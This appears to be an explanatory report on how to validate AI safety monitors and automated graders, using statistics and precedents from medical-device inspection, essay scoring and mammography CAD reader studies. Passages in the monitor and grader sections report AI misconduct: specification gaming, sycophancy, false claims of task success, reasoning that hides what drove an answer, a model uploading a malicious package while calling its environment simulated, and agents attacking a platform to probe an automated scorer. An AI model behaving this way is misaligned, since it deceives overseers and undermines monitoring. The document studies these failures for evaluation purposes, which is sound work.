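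Imperfect-reference bias comes from errors in the reference standard. If patients with a normal first reading have no follow-up, some will have cancers that the test counts as healthy tissue, so a correct mark on one of these cancers is scored as a false alarm. When bad cases are rare, even a small error rate among reviewers can make an AI monitor look much worse than it is. Suppose 50 of 10,000 transcripts are truly bad, and reviewers also label 1% of the harmless ones as bad. About 150 transcripts are then labeled bad, and a perfect monitor would appear to miss two-thirds of them.

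### How many bad cases a test needs

Even an unbiased test can mislead if it is too small. The simplest calculation is for a test in which the monitor misses nothing. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability that it catches all n bad cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need enough cases to bring this probability down to 5%:

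(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the test needs 299 bad cases. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the formula gives roughly 3/p. If the monitor misses none of n bad cases, its miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Bad cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
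| Miss rate under 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate under 5% | 59 |
| Miss rate under 1% | 299 |
| Miss rate under 0.1% | 2,995 |

Manufacturers already use this calculation for software that inspects medical devices on the production line. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe how it applies to high-risk devices such as stents and pacemakers. Engineers call it the success-run theorem and write it as:

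n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Reliability here is the probability that the inspection detects a defect, or one minus the miss rate. High-risk inspections typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which again means testing the inspection on 299 defective items with no misses.

A good monitor can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 cases. The developer can instead plan a larger test that tolerates a few misses. Missing at most one of 473 cases, or at most two of 628, supports the same claim. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it adds cases after every miss until the monitor passes.

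Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real commands, too few to support a strong claim. Even if auto mode had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still have been almost 6%.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but developers often produce many variations of a few scenarios. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With 10 scenarios, 30 variations of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases give about as much information as 19 independent ones.

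The same calculation applies to false alarms. A monitor that looks for rare misconduct may need a specificity of 99.99%, and its developer would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms to demonstrate this. Harmless transcripts are easy to collect, but someone still has to establish that they are harmless.

### What tests of monitors have found

Yang and colleagues published AutoMonitor-Bench in January 2026 and used it to test 22 models as monitors, most of them cheap to run. Its paired cases fall into three categories:

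| Category | Cases | How the bad responses arose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | From existing collections of harmful answers and insecure code |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | A misleading cue made a model abandon a correct answer |
| Specification gaming | 876 | The task setup contained a loophole, and two experts agreed that the model exploited it |

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). Safety violations were the easiest to catch, while sycophancy was often missed. When a monitor had to quote evidence for its verdict, it missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms on harmless responses in that category. Stronger models have since replaced many of those tested, so the individual scores are out of date, but the large differences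 between categories are a good reason to report results for each category separately.

The study also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as a monitor. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate for that kind of code from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but the same model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on all 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of unfamiliar specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A developer that tested the monitor only on the kind of misconduct in its training data would have thought it almost perfect.

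LLM monitors did poorly at spotting false claims of success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. No combination of five models and five sets of instructions had an AUC above 0.65 on customer-service tasks, even when the model also received the full task specification. On the tasks with database records, the best AUC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The monitors gave too much weight to confident closing messages on the customer-service tasks and to long series of actions on the database tasks. A simple statistical classifier reached AUCs of 0.83 on the customer-service tasks and 0.95 on the database tasks.

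Several companies also monitor a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) planted misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and counted a switch to the suggested answer as misbehaviour. The monitor missed few of these switches, but it scored 54.7% on a measure of over-sensitivity when it read the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-14B.

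That figure is the monitor's overall flag rate multiplied by the share of answers that the cue did not change, not a false alarm rate. The monitor must therefore have flagged more than half of the model's responses. A monitor that flags so many responses will let few bad cases escape, so its low escape rate is little evidence that it can tell good reasoning from bad.

A monitor of this kind can also fail because the model's reasoning leaves out information the monitor needs. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this by experiment rather than expert opinion. They gave models difficult diagnosis tasks with and without one fact about the patient, such as sex, and generated up to 2,000 answers for each version. If a model reached the correct diagnosis 60% of the time with the fact and 48% without it, the fact must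 have influenced at least (60 − 48) / 60, or 20%, of the correct answers. A monitorable model should mention the fact as a reason at least that often.

On a thyroid diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, yet the model's reasoning almost never gave sex as a reason. Without any reasoning, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis, so it was not just justifying an answer it already had. An LLM judged whether the reasoning used each fact, and it agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for misconduct and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to dangerous behaviour in leading models. The method also cannot measure false alarms, because a model that listed every fact as a reason would get a perfect score.

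### Whether the bad cases resemble real ones

In almost all of these studies, the researchers produced the bad cases themselves or provoked a model into producing them, because real misconduct is rare and often unrecorded. Auto mode is one of the few monitors with published results on both real and artificial cases.

| Test set for auto mode | Bad actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
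| Real commands that exceeded the user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions that the monitor read | 91 | 70.3% |

The first two rows are Anthropic's own results. The gap between them is probably not due to chance, because the plausible range for the artificial cases, roughly 4% to 7%, lies entirely below the range for the real ones. The test on artificial cases was larger and more precise, but it was a poor guide to the rate on real commands. This does not prove that artificial cases are easier, because the two sets contain different kinds of misconduct.

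The last two rows come from an independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which used 128 requests that left the scope or risk of the task unclear. It also found a false alarm rate of 19.8%, far above Anthropic's 0.4%. The monitor never read about 50 of the 115 actions it missed, in part because auto mode lets agents edit files within a project without a check. An LLM labelled the actions, with some human verification, and people could reasonably disagree about many of the labels. Because the evaluation consists entirely of hard cases, it is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. It is closer to what FDA calls a stress test, which a developer should report alongside results on ordinary cases.

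How testers make the bad cases can affect a monitor's results. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured miss rate of a monitor OpenAI had previously used ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending only on how they produced the transcripts of misconduct. Artificial transcripts sometimes contained wording from the testers' instructions that revealed the misconduct, although in some cases such wording led the monitor to excuse it.

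Real incidents can also have features that no tester thought to include in a test. Griffin and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while describing its environment as simulated. In Anthropic's later tests, the company's monitoring system flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Griffin and colleagues know of no published test that had included this kind of reasoning.

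They argue that a developer should explain why its artificial cases are informative about real ones. Developers often answer that their test is harsher than reality, so a monitor that passes it will also handle real misconduct. But the developer can dismiss a bad result by calling the test unrealistic, and a good result may mean that the test was less harsh than the developer believed.

Device manufacturers have a similar shortage of real defects. Zanon Diaz and colleagues report that good practice allows artificial defects when real ones are unavailable. The test set should be 25% to 50% defective and include both borderline and obvious items. They also propose running new inspection software on the production line for two or three months with its output hidden, while people continue to inspect every item, and then comparing the software's results with theirs. An AI company could similarly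 run a new monitor with its output hidden while staff review a random sample of sessions. This would give a realistic false alarm rate, but if misconduct is rare, the sample would probably contain too few cases of it to estimate the miss rate.

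## Tests of automated graders

Developers average a grader's verdicts over many answers and report one figure, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused. A grader's mistakes therefore affect the overall figure, while a monitor's mistake affects the case on which it occurs. Nobody can tell from the figure how many verdicts were wrong, because a perfect score could come from a grader that passes every answer from any model.

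Smaller errors also distort claims about safety. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another 4% of the time. A grader that catches half of the harmful answers and wrongly fails 1% of the harmless ones will report rates of about 1.5% and 3.0%. The second model's rate is four times the first's but appears to be only twice as high. A company that set its limit for release at 3.5% would approve the second model, even though its true rate is above the limit.

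### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Testers who know how often a grader errs can work back from the observed score to the true one. Work on graders usually counts a good answer as the positive case. Sensitivity is then the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. (For monitors it is the other way round, because the positive case is a bad one.)

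The answers that pass are a mixture of good answers that the grader judged correctly and bad answers that it let through:

Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to LLM judges.

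Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and two models with observed pass rates of 0.62 and 0.69:

| Case | Observed rate | Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Second model | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Second model, if the grader is more lenient with it | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.39 / 0.60 | 0.65 |

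The grader scores the first model too high and the second too low, so the measured gap is 7 points instead of the true 10. With these error rates, the grader overstates true rates below two-thirds and understates those above.

In the last row, the grader correctly rejects only 70% of the second model's bad answers instead of 80%. The true gap between the models is then half as large, at 5 points. A company that measured specificity only on the first model's answers would not know this.

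### How certain the corrected score is

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, testers need a calibration set of answers that both people and the grader have marked. This set is usually small because human marking is expensive, and any error in the estimates carries over to the corrected score. The corrected score's confidence interval must therefore account for uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test set.

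Suppose the first model's score of 0.62 comes from 1,000 test answers, and the calibration set contains 100 good and 100 bad answers. Counting only the uncertainty from the test set, the corrected rate of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about ±0.04. Lee and colleagues' basic variance formula, which also counts the uncertainty from the calibration set, gives about ±0.08. Grading a million more answers would only narrow this to about ±0.07, because the calibration set would be no larger. If the second model has a separate test set and calibration set of the same sizes, the interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the test could not establish which model was better.

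Lee and colleagues checked their method in simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the grader's two kinds of error canceled out.

A company with 200 human-labelled answers could also report how many the human graders passed, without using an automated grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when it is better to use those labels to calibrate an automated grader and then have it grade a very large test set. Their condition implies that, for calibration to be better, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right about 85% of the time if the true pass rate is 50%, 93% if it is 90%, and 99% if it is 99%.

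None of the seven LLM judges tested met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark. Safety tests often have high pass rates, so a grader may need to be almost perfect before it measures the failure rate better than a modest sample graded by humans. An imperfect grader can still help find rare failures that such a sample would miss.

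### Why calibration may not carry over to another model

The correction assumes that the grader's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is good or bad. If so, testers can reuse a calibration set even when a new model gets many more answers right. But the assumption fails if one model's bad answers are more persuasive than another's, or if the grader gives higher scores to answers in a familiar style.

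In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Two LLMs, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
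|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Correction with one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Same correction, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Alternative method (PPI++), calibrated on each model | 14.9 | 13.7 |

The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as grader and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. In both cases the confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant. Calibrating the correction separately for each model removed this false confidence but gave intervals too wide to be useful.

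The PPI++ method takes the human marks on a model's labelled answers and adjusts them by part of the difference between the grader's average score on the test set and its average score on those labelled answers. The method correctly identified the winner but overstated its lead.

The cause was a grader that could hardly tell Gemma 3's good biology answers from its bad ones. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. For Gemma 3's answers, J was 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small J turns a small calibration error into a large error in the result.

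Fiedler recommends that testers report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. These figures were a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where J was moderate and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, yet the shared correction produced an estimate, with high confidence, that Gemma 3 was between 6 and 9 points behind. A company that wants to show its new model is safer than the last should therefore have people mark a sample of answers from both.

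### Agreement with experts

The correction treats human marks as the truth, but experts often disagree about whether an answer about health or safety is acceptable. Researchers therefore compare how well a grader agrees with experts to how well the experts agree with one another.

The plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a mental health safety test, an LLM's verdicts matched those of experts 78% to 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39:

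Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 85% of conversations harmful, they will agree on 74.5% by chance. Actual agreement of 83% then gives a kappa of just 0.33.

One of the better results comes from a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for chance. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the LLM judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. A consensus of three people contains less random error than one person's rating and is therefore easier to agree with, so the higher figure does not mean that the judge was better than a clinician. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the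 company that developed the test.

It is fairer to compare each clinician with the majority of the others. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) did this when clinicians and an LLM judged which of two responses was safer. Individual clinicians matched the majority 80.0% of the time, and the LLM 71.6%. The LLM did as well as clinicians on overall preference, so a validation that reported only that result would have hidden its weakness on safety.

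A grader has less of a standard to match when experts disagree. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with marking criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for the benchmark's GPT-4.1 grader. (F1 combines sensitivity and predictive value, and macro F1 averages it over the "met" and "not met" verdicts.) Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. The paper argues that their disagreement, on about 22.5% of cases, limits how well any grader can score. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, where pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.51.

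The marking criteria can also be wrong for the setting. Hisada and colleagues graded responses with their adapted criteria and with a plain machine translation. Among the criteria they had changed, 17.7% of verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same material again. The ranking of the 18 models hardly changed, so a check of the ranking alone would have missed most of these errors.

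Some automated graders err toward leniency and others toward harshness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges rated whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLMs scored safety an average of 0.95 points lower than clinicians did. Adding more LLM judges does not correct leniency that they all share.

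Few studies set a pass mark for the grader in advance. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is an exception. Three senior physicians marked 159 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the researchers compared each physician with a reference drawn from the other two. The grader was acceptable if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro F1 included the physicians' average. The second option is a weak test because a smaller study has a wider interval, which makes it easier for a poor grader to pass.

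### Acceptance thresholds in essay scoring

Testing organisations have used software to score essays for many years and have common thresholds for accepting it. Most follow a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) confirms that the 2012 values are still widely used. The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

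ACT, which runs a US college admission test, adds two standards of its own. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes a test of ACT's current software on 5,128 essays, all written for prompts that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Threshold | ACT's result across four writing skills |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between software and a human | At least 0.70 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
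| Fall in QWK compared with two humans | Less than 0.10 | No fall |
| Difference in average score, in standard deviations | At most 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Identical scores (ACT standard) | At least 60% | 70% to 73% |
| Scores within one point (ACT standard) | At least 95% | Over 99% |

The results were less consistent for individual prompts. Wood and colleagues checked 44 combinations of prompt and skill, and in ten of them the software's average score differed from the human average by more than the limit. If the software does not meet the thresholds for a prompt, ACT can send the essays to two human scorers. The developer of a safety grader could likewise check each type of harm separately and use human graders for those where the software does not meet the thresholds.

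The usual argument for 0.70 is that a correlation that high explains about half of the variance in scores. The figure is a convention and isn't calculated from how much error a student or a university can tolerate. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) asks what level is good enough for use and what level is attainable when human scores contain errors.

An automated grader can agree with a human as well as a second human does and still have room to improve. If two raters' errors are independent and their scores correlate at 0.83, a perfect grader would correlate with either of them at √0.83, or about 0.91. ACT's software reached 0.85 on the skills where its human raters agreed at 0.83, so it agreed with a human better than a second human did but fell short of 0.91. A safety grader that agrees with clinicians as well as they agree with one another could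 likewise improve.

Testing organisations also keep checking the software after they accept it. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a system that scored 9.7 million written responses from school pupils. People rescored 28% of them, including a random sample of about 10% and responses the software scored with low confidence. The human score was final. The state's contractors compared human and automated scores every day and retrained the software on current responses.

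New Zealand's qualifications authority commissioned an outside review of the software it uses to score one writing assessment. In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) found a mean QWK of 0.763 and judged the software fit for continued use in that assessment. But for "accuracy", which covers grammar and spelling, QWK was below 0.70 on three of the four tasks. The sample was mostly difficult cases, so the figures do not describe performance on all scripts, and the reviewers suggested adding a random sample. They also said the authority would have to validate the software separately for any other assessment before using it there.

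AI developers could adopt this combination of thresholds set in advance, separate checks and continued human scoring, but they would need to change the thresholds. QWK measures agreement across the whole range of scores, so a high value can hide missed faults. A safety grader therefore also needs to meet a minimum for the share of bad answers it marks as failing.

### Systems that optimise against their grader

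A grader's error rates on ordinary answers can stop applying when a system has many chances to find the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 20% of bad answers. If a system produces ten different bad answers and keeps any that pass, and the grader's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Training can have a similar effect because it reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Testers should calibrate the grader on answers the system produces after training as well as before.

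Authors can cheaply exploit automated graders of scientific papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, took 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, and had an LLM rewrite each one after reading an AI review of it. The rewrites involved no new experiments and cost about $0.25 per paper, but they raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Some of the rewriting may have made papers clearer, but the changes were mostly stylistic, and many of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the results did not support.

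AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. Averaging several AI reviewers would therefore leave much of their shared error. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, human scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for AI scores. This comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores help determine which papers the conference accepts.

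Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should test AI systems before letting them write reviews. They propose three requirements: tests of resistance to manipulation, including simple rewriting; proven accuracy with an acceptable false alarm rate; and publication of the instructions and model versions in use. Even a system that resisted manipulation and preserved a diversity of opinions would not, in their view, be ready to replace reviewers, because conferences would still have to decide who is accountable for its mistakes. Their requirements would suit safety graders too, although publishing the exact instructions could make a grader easier to exploit.

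A system may also target the scoring process. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR inferred this motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

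Correcting for a grader's sensitivity and specificity cannot fix a score that a system obtained by tampering, because the correction is valid only if the grader marked genuine work. Developers therefore have to protect the scoring process from the system under test and check for interference before they rely on the result.

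## Reader studies in radiology

In a reader study, radiologists judge a set of cases with and without the software, and researchers compare their accuracy. A standalone test counts the program's correct and false marks, but a patient benefits from a correct mark only if a radiologist acts on it. The maker of a detection program usually needs a reader study unless it can compare the program directly with an earlier one.

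### Variation between readers and between cases

The FDA recommends a multiple-reader multiple-case (MRMC) design, in which a group of radiologists reads a set of cases both with and without the software. In the fully crossed version, every reader judges every case independently, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

For each case, the reader can first make the decision they would make in the clinic, such as whether to recall the woman, and then rate the likelihood of disease on a scale such as 1 to 100. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give an ROC curve. FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve for the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results.

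The ROC curve matters because software can make radiologists recall more women without making them any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been read as negative, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. The software raised sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1% and the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 23.9%. On a standard model of the ROC curve (two normal distributions with equal spread), radiologists without the software would have found about 41.5% of the cancers if they had lowered their threshold enough to reach the same false alarm rate. This is a rough calculation from pooled figures, but it suggests that most of the gain came from recalling more women.

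The analysis also has to allow for chance in which readers and cases were chosen. For example, three radiologists might each read 1,000 cancers with and without a program, and their sensitivity might rise by 8, 4 and 0 percentage points with it, an average of 4. If average sensitivity was 80% without the program, treating all 3,000 readings in each condition as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 6 points, which looks like solid evidence of a benefit.

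However, the evidence for a claim about radiologists in general comes from only three people, one of whom gained nothing. An interval based on the spread of their gains runs from about −6 to 14 points. Showing them another 10,000 cancers would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from differences between radiologists. If 15 radiologists had the same average gain and spread, the interval would be about 2 to 6 points.

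For a fully crossed study with R readers and C cases, the uncertainty has three parts:

Variance of the average gain = V(readers) / R + V(cases) / C + V(remainder) / (R × C)

V(readers) measures how much the gain varies between readers, and V(cases) measures how much it varies between cases. The remainder covers all other variation, including differences in how readers respond to the same case. Adding cases reduces the V(cases) and remainder terms but not the V(readers) term, while adding readers does not change the V(cases) term.

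The study of 19 radiologists reported a statistically significant gain in sensitivity, but it included only 31 cancers, and its test treated the 589 readings of them as separate observations. Sensitivity improved for 17 of the 19 radiologists, so the result does not depend on one or two unusual readers. But the software led to only 58 more detections, which could in principle have come from as few as four cancers that nearly every radiologist found after seeing the software's mark. A different sample of cancers might therefore have given a much smaller gain.

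The readers also have to resemble the people who will use the product. FDA warns that a small group with similar training, such as radiologists who all work at one clinic, may not represent other users. FDA advises manufacturers that reuse test cases to recruit new readers for each study.

### Sequential and cross-over designs

In a sequential study, a radiologist reads a case unaided and records a judgment, then immediately sees the software's marks and may revise that judgment. This matches the instructions for second-reader software. Because the two judgments come minutes apart, the radiologist's alertness and standards have little time to change, which reduces random variation.

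A radiologist who reads a case unaided and then again with the software spends longer on it, so some of the benefit may come from the second look rather than the software's marks. FDA raises this concern for studies whose reading procedure differs from the one on the product's label. A radiologist who knows that help is coming may be less thorough in the unaided reading or report fewer doubtful findings, which would make the software look more useful than it is. To prevent this, FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases for each radiologist to read only unaided, and telling the radiologist which ones only after the unaided judgment.

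In a cross-over study, radiologists read the same cases in two sessions. Researchers randomly split the cases in half. In the first session, radiologists read one half unaided and the other half with the software, and in the second session they swap the halves. If a radiologist is tired or unusually cautious in one session, this affects both conditions equally and cancels out of the comparison.

The main danger in a cross-over study is that radiologists remember cases from the first session. FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions and says a longer gap may be advisable. It asks for supporting data if the manufacturer chooses a different interval. The separate sessions also add random variation, so the estimate is less precise than in a sequential study of the same size. FDA considers the cross-over design particularly suitable for software that shows its marks during the first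 reading.

The two designs also differ in which effects of automation bias they can reveal. In a sequential study, the radiologist records an unaided judgment before seeing the software's marks. If the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist may then withdraw a correct finding, but the missing mark cannot have discouraged them from searching that area during the unaided reading. A study with separate sessions can detect both effects.

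Researchers must also choose what to compare the software with. The usual comparison is a single unaided radiologist, but FDA also accepts double reading by two clinicians for second-reader software. This can be a harder test, since FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look cites studies in which double reading raised sensitivity by 5% to 15%. Software that improves on one radiologist working alone may therefore still be worse than a second clinician's reading.

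### The evidence behind the first programs

Early evidence for mammography software relied heavily on estimates of what radiologists would do if they saw the software's marks. When FDA approved the ImageChecker in 1998, it announced that radiologists' detection rate had risen from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The Gray Sheet reported that an FDA medical officer had told the advisory panel that the program could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists identified at the time.

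*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) reports a test of a program that AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000) identifies as the ImageChecker. The researchers collected earlier mammograms from 427 women whose cancers radiologists had later found at screening. Panels of radiologists read them without knowing the outcome and concluded that 115 had warranted recall. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%.

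Burhenne concluded that the software could potentially have reduced missed cancers by 77%. This is an upper limit because it assumes the radiologist would have acted on every correct mark on a missed cancer. Sensitivity would have risen from 79% to 95% by the study's method of counting. FDA announced a lower figure of almost 88%. If the two estimates rest on similar data, the lower figure would mean that radiologists acted on only about half of those marks.

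The same study measured the recall rate of 14 radiologists before and after they received the software. The rate fell from 8.3% to 7.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study compared different women at different times, so other changes could have hidden an effect of the software.

The application for Second Look made an explicit allowance for marks that radiologists would dismiss. Three radiologists independently read 377 earlier mammograms of women who later had a cancer diagnosis. In 177 of them, at least one of the three recommended further tests at the site of the later cancer. Second Look marked 62.7% of these, or 111 cancers. If two of the three radiologists had recommended tests for a marked cancer, it counted as two-thirds of a detection. Added together, the marked cancers counted as 80.3 detections. The researchers divided this by 306, the largest plausible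 number of visible missed cancers:

80.3 / 306 = 26.2%

FDA called this a minimum reduction in missed cancers. The calculation is cautious in some ways, such as assuming that all 64 cancers that no panel member picked out were visible. But it also assumes that the software doesn't cause radiologists to miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked, and nobody measured how many cancers radiologists found while using it.

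In a second study of the program, ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms, first unaided and then with the program's marks. They recommended further tests for 657 women before seeing the marks and 677 after, which is good evidence that the software led to few extra tests. The study could not show much about cancer detection because, at the usual rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, it would have included only about 20 cancers. If radiologists missed a fifth of them unaided, a 26% reduction in misses would mean one more cancer detected.

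The same ten radiologists had recommended further tests for 13.3% of women in the months before the study, but for 16.6% during it, before they saw any marks. FDA's summary treats the difference as ordinary variation in how radiologists work. The radiologists may instead have become more cautious because they were taking part in a study.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Stephen Taplin and colleagues (2006) tested what happens when the software fails to mark a visible cancer. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* describes the experiment. Nineteen radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software, in sessions six months apart. A third of the women were diagnosed with cancer within a year, a third in the following year, and a third remained free of cancer.

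Overall sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year was almost the same in both conditions. But the average hid a difference between marked and unmarked cancers:

| Cancers diagnosed within a year | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Marked by the software | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Not marked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

When radiologists used the software, their sensitivity for cancers it did not mark fell from 37.4% to 30.1%, so they missed about a fifth of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have found. Even without the software, they found far fewer of the unmarked cancers than the marked ones, presumably because the unmarked ones were harder to see. That difficulty does not explain the fall, since the same radiologists read the same cancers both times. A general reluctance to recall women is also an unlikely cause, because it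 should have reduced sensitivity for marked cancers too. Taplin thought the radiologists may have been trusting the software over their own judgment, which is automation bias. The difference between marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant, and a similar pattern appeared for cancers diagnosed in the second year.

The software also made radiologists slightly better at recognising healthy women. This fits the same explanation, because a radiologist who is reassured when the software marks nothing will dismiss more harmless shadows as well as more cancers. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, note that the effect in Taplin's study concerned visible lesions without calcium deposits. According to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms*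 (2006), Taplin and colleagues recommended training radiologists to look for masses, asymmetries and distortions in the structure of the breast, which software tends to miss.

A company that tests an AI monitor together with human reviewers should likewise report separately how often the reviewers catch misconduct that the monitor missed, because their average performance could stay the same even if they got worse at catching those cases.

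### Marks that radiologists ignored

*CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) reports on a later study that found almost no effect of any kind. Elodia Cole and colleagues applied two CAD programs to images from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which had not used CAD. Each program had its own group of radiologists and its own set of 300 cases, half of them cancers. The radiologists read each case first without the software and then with it.

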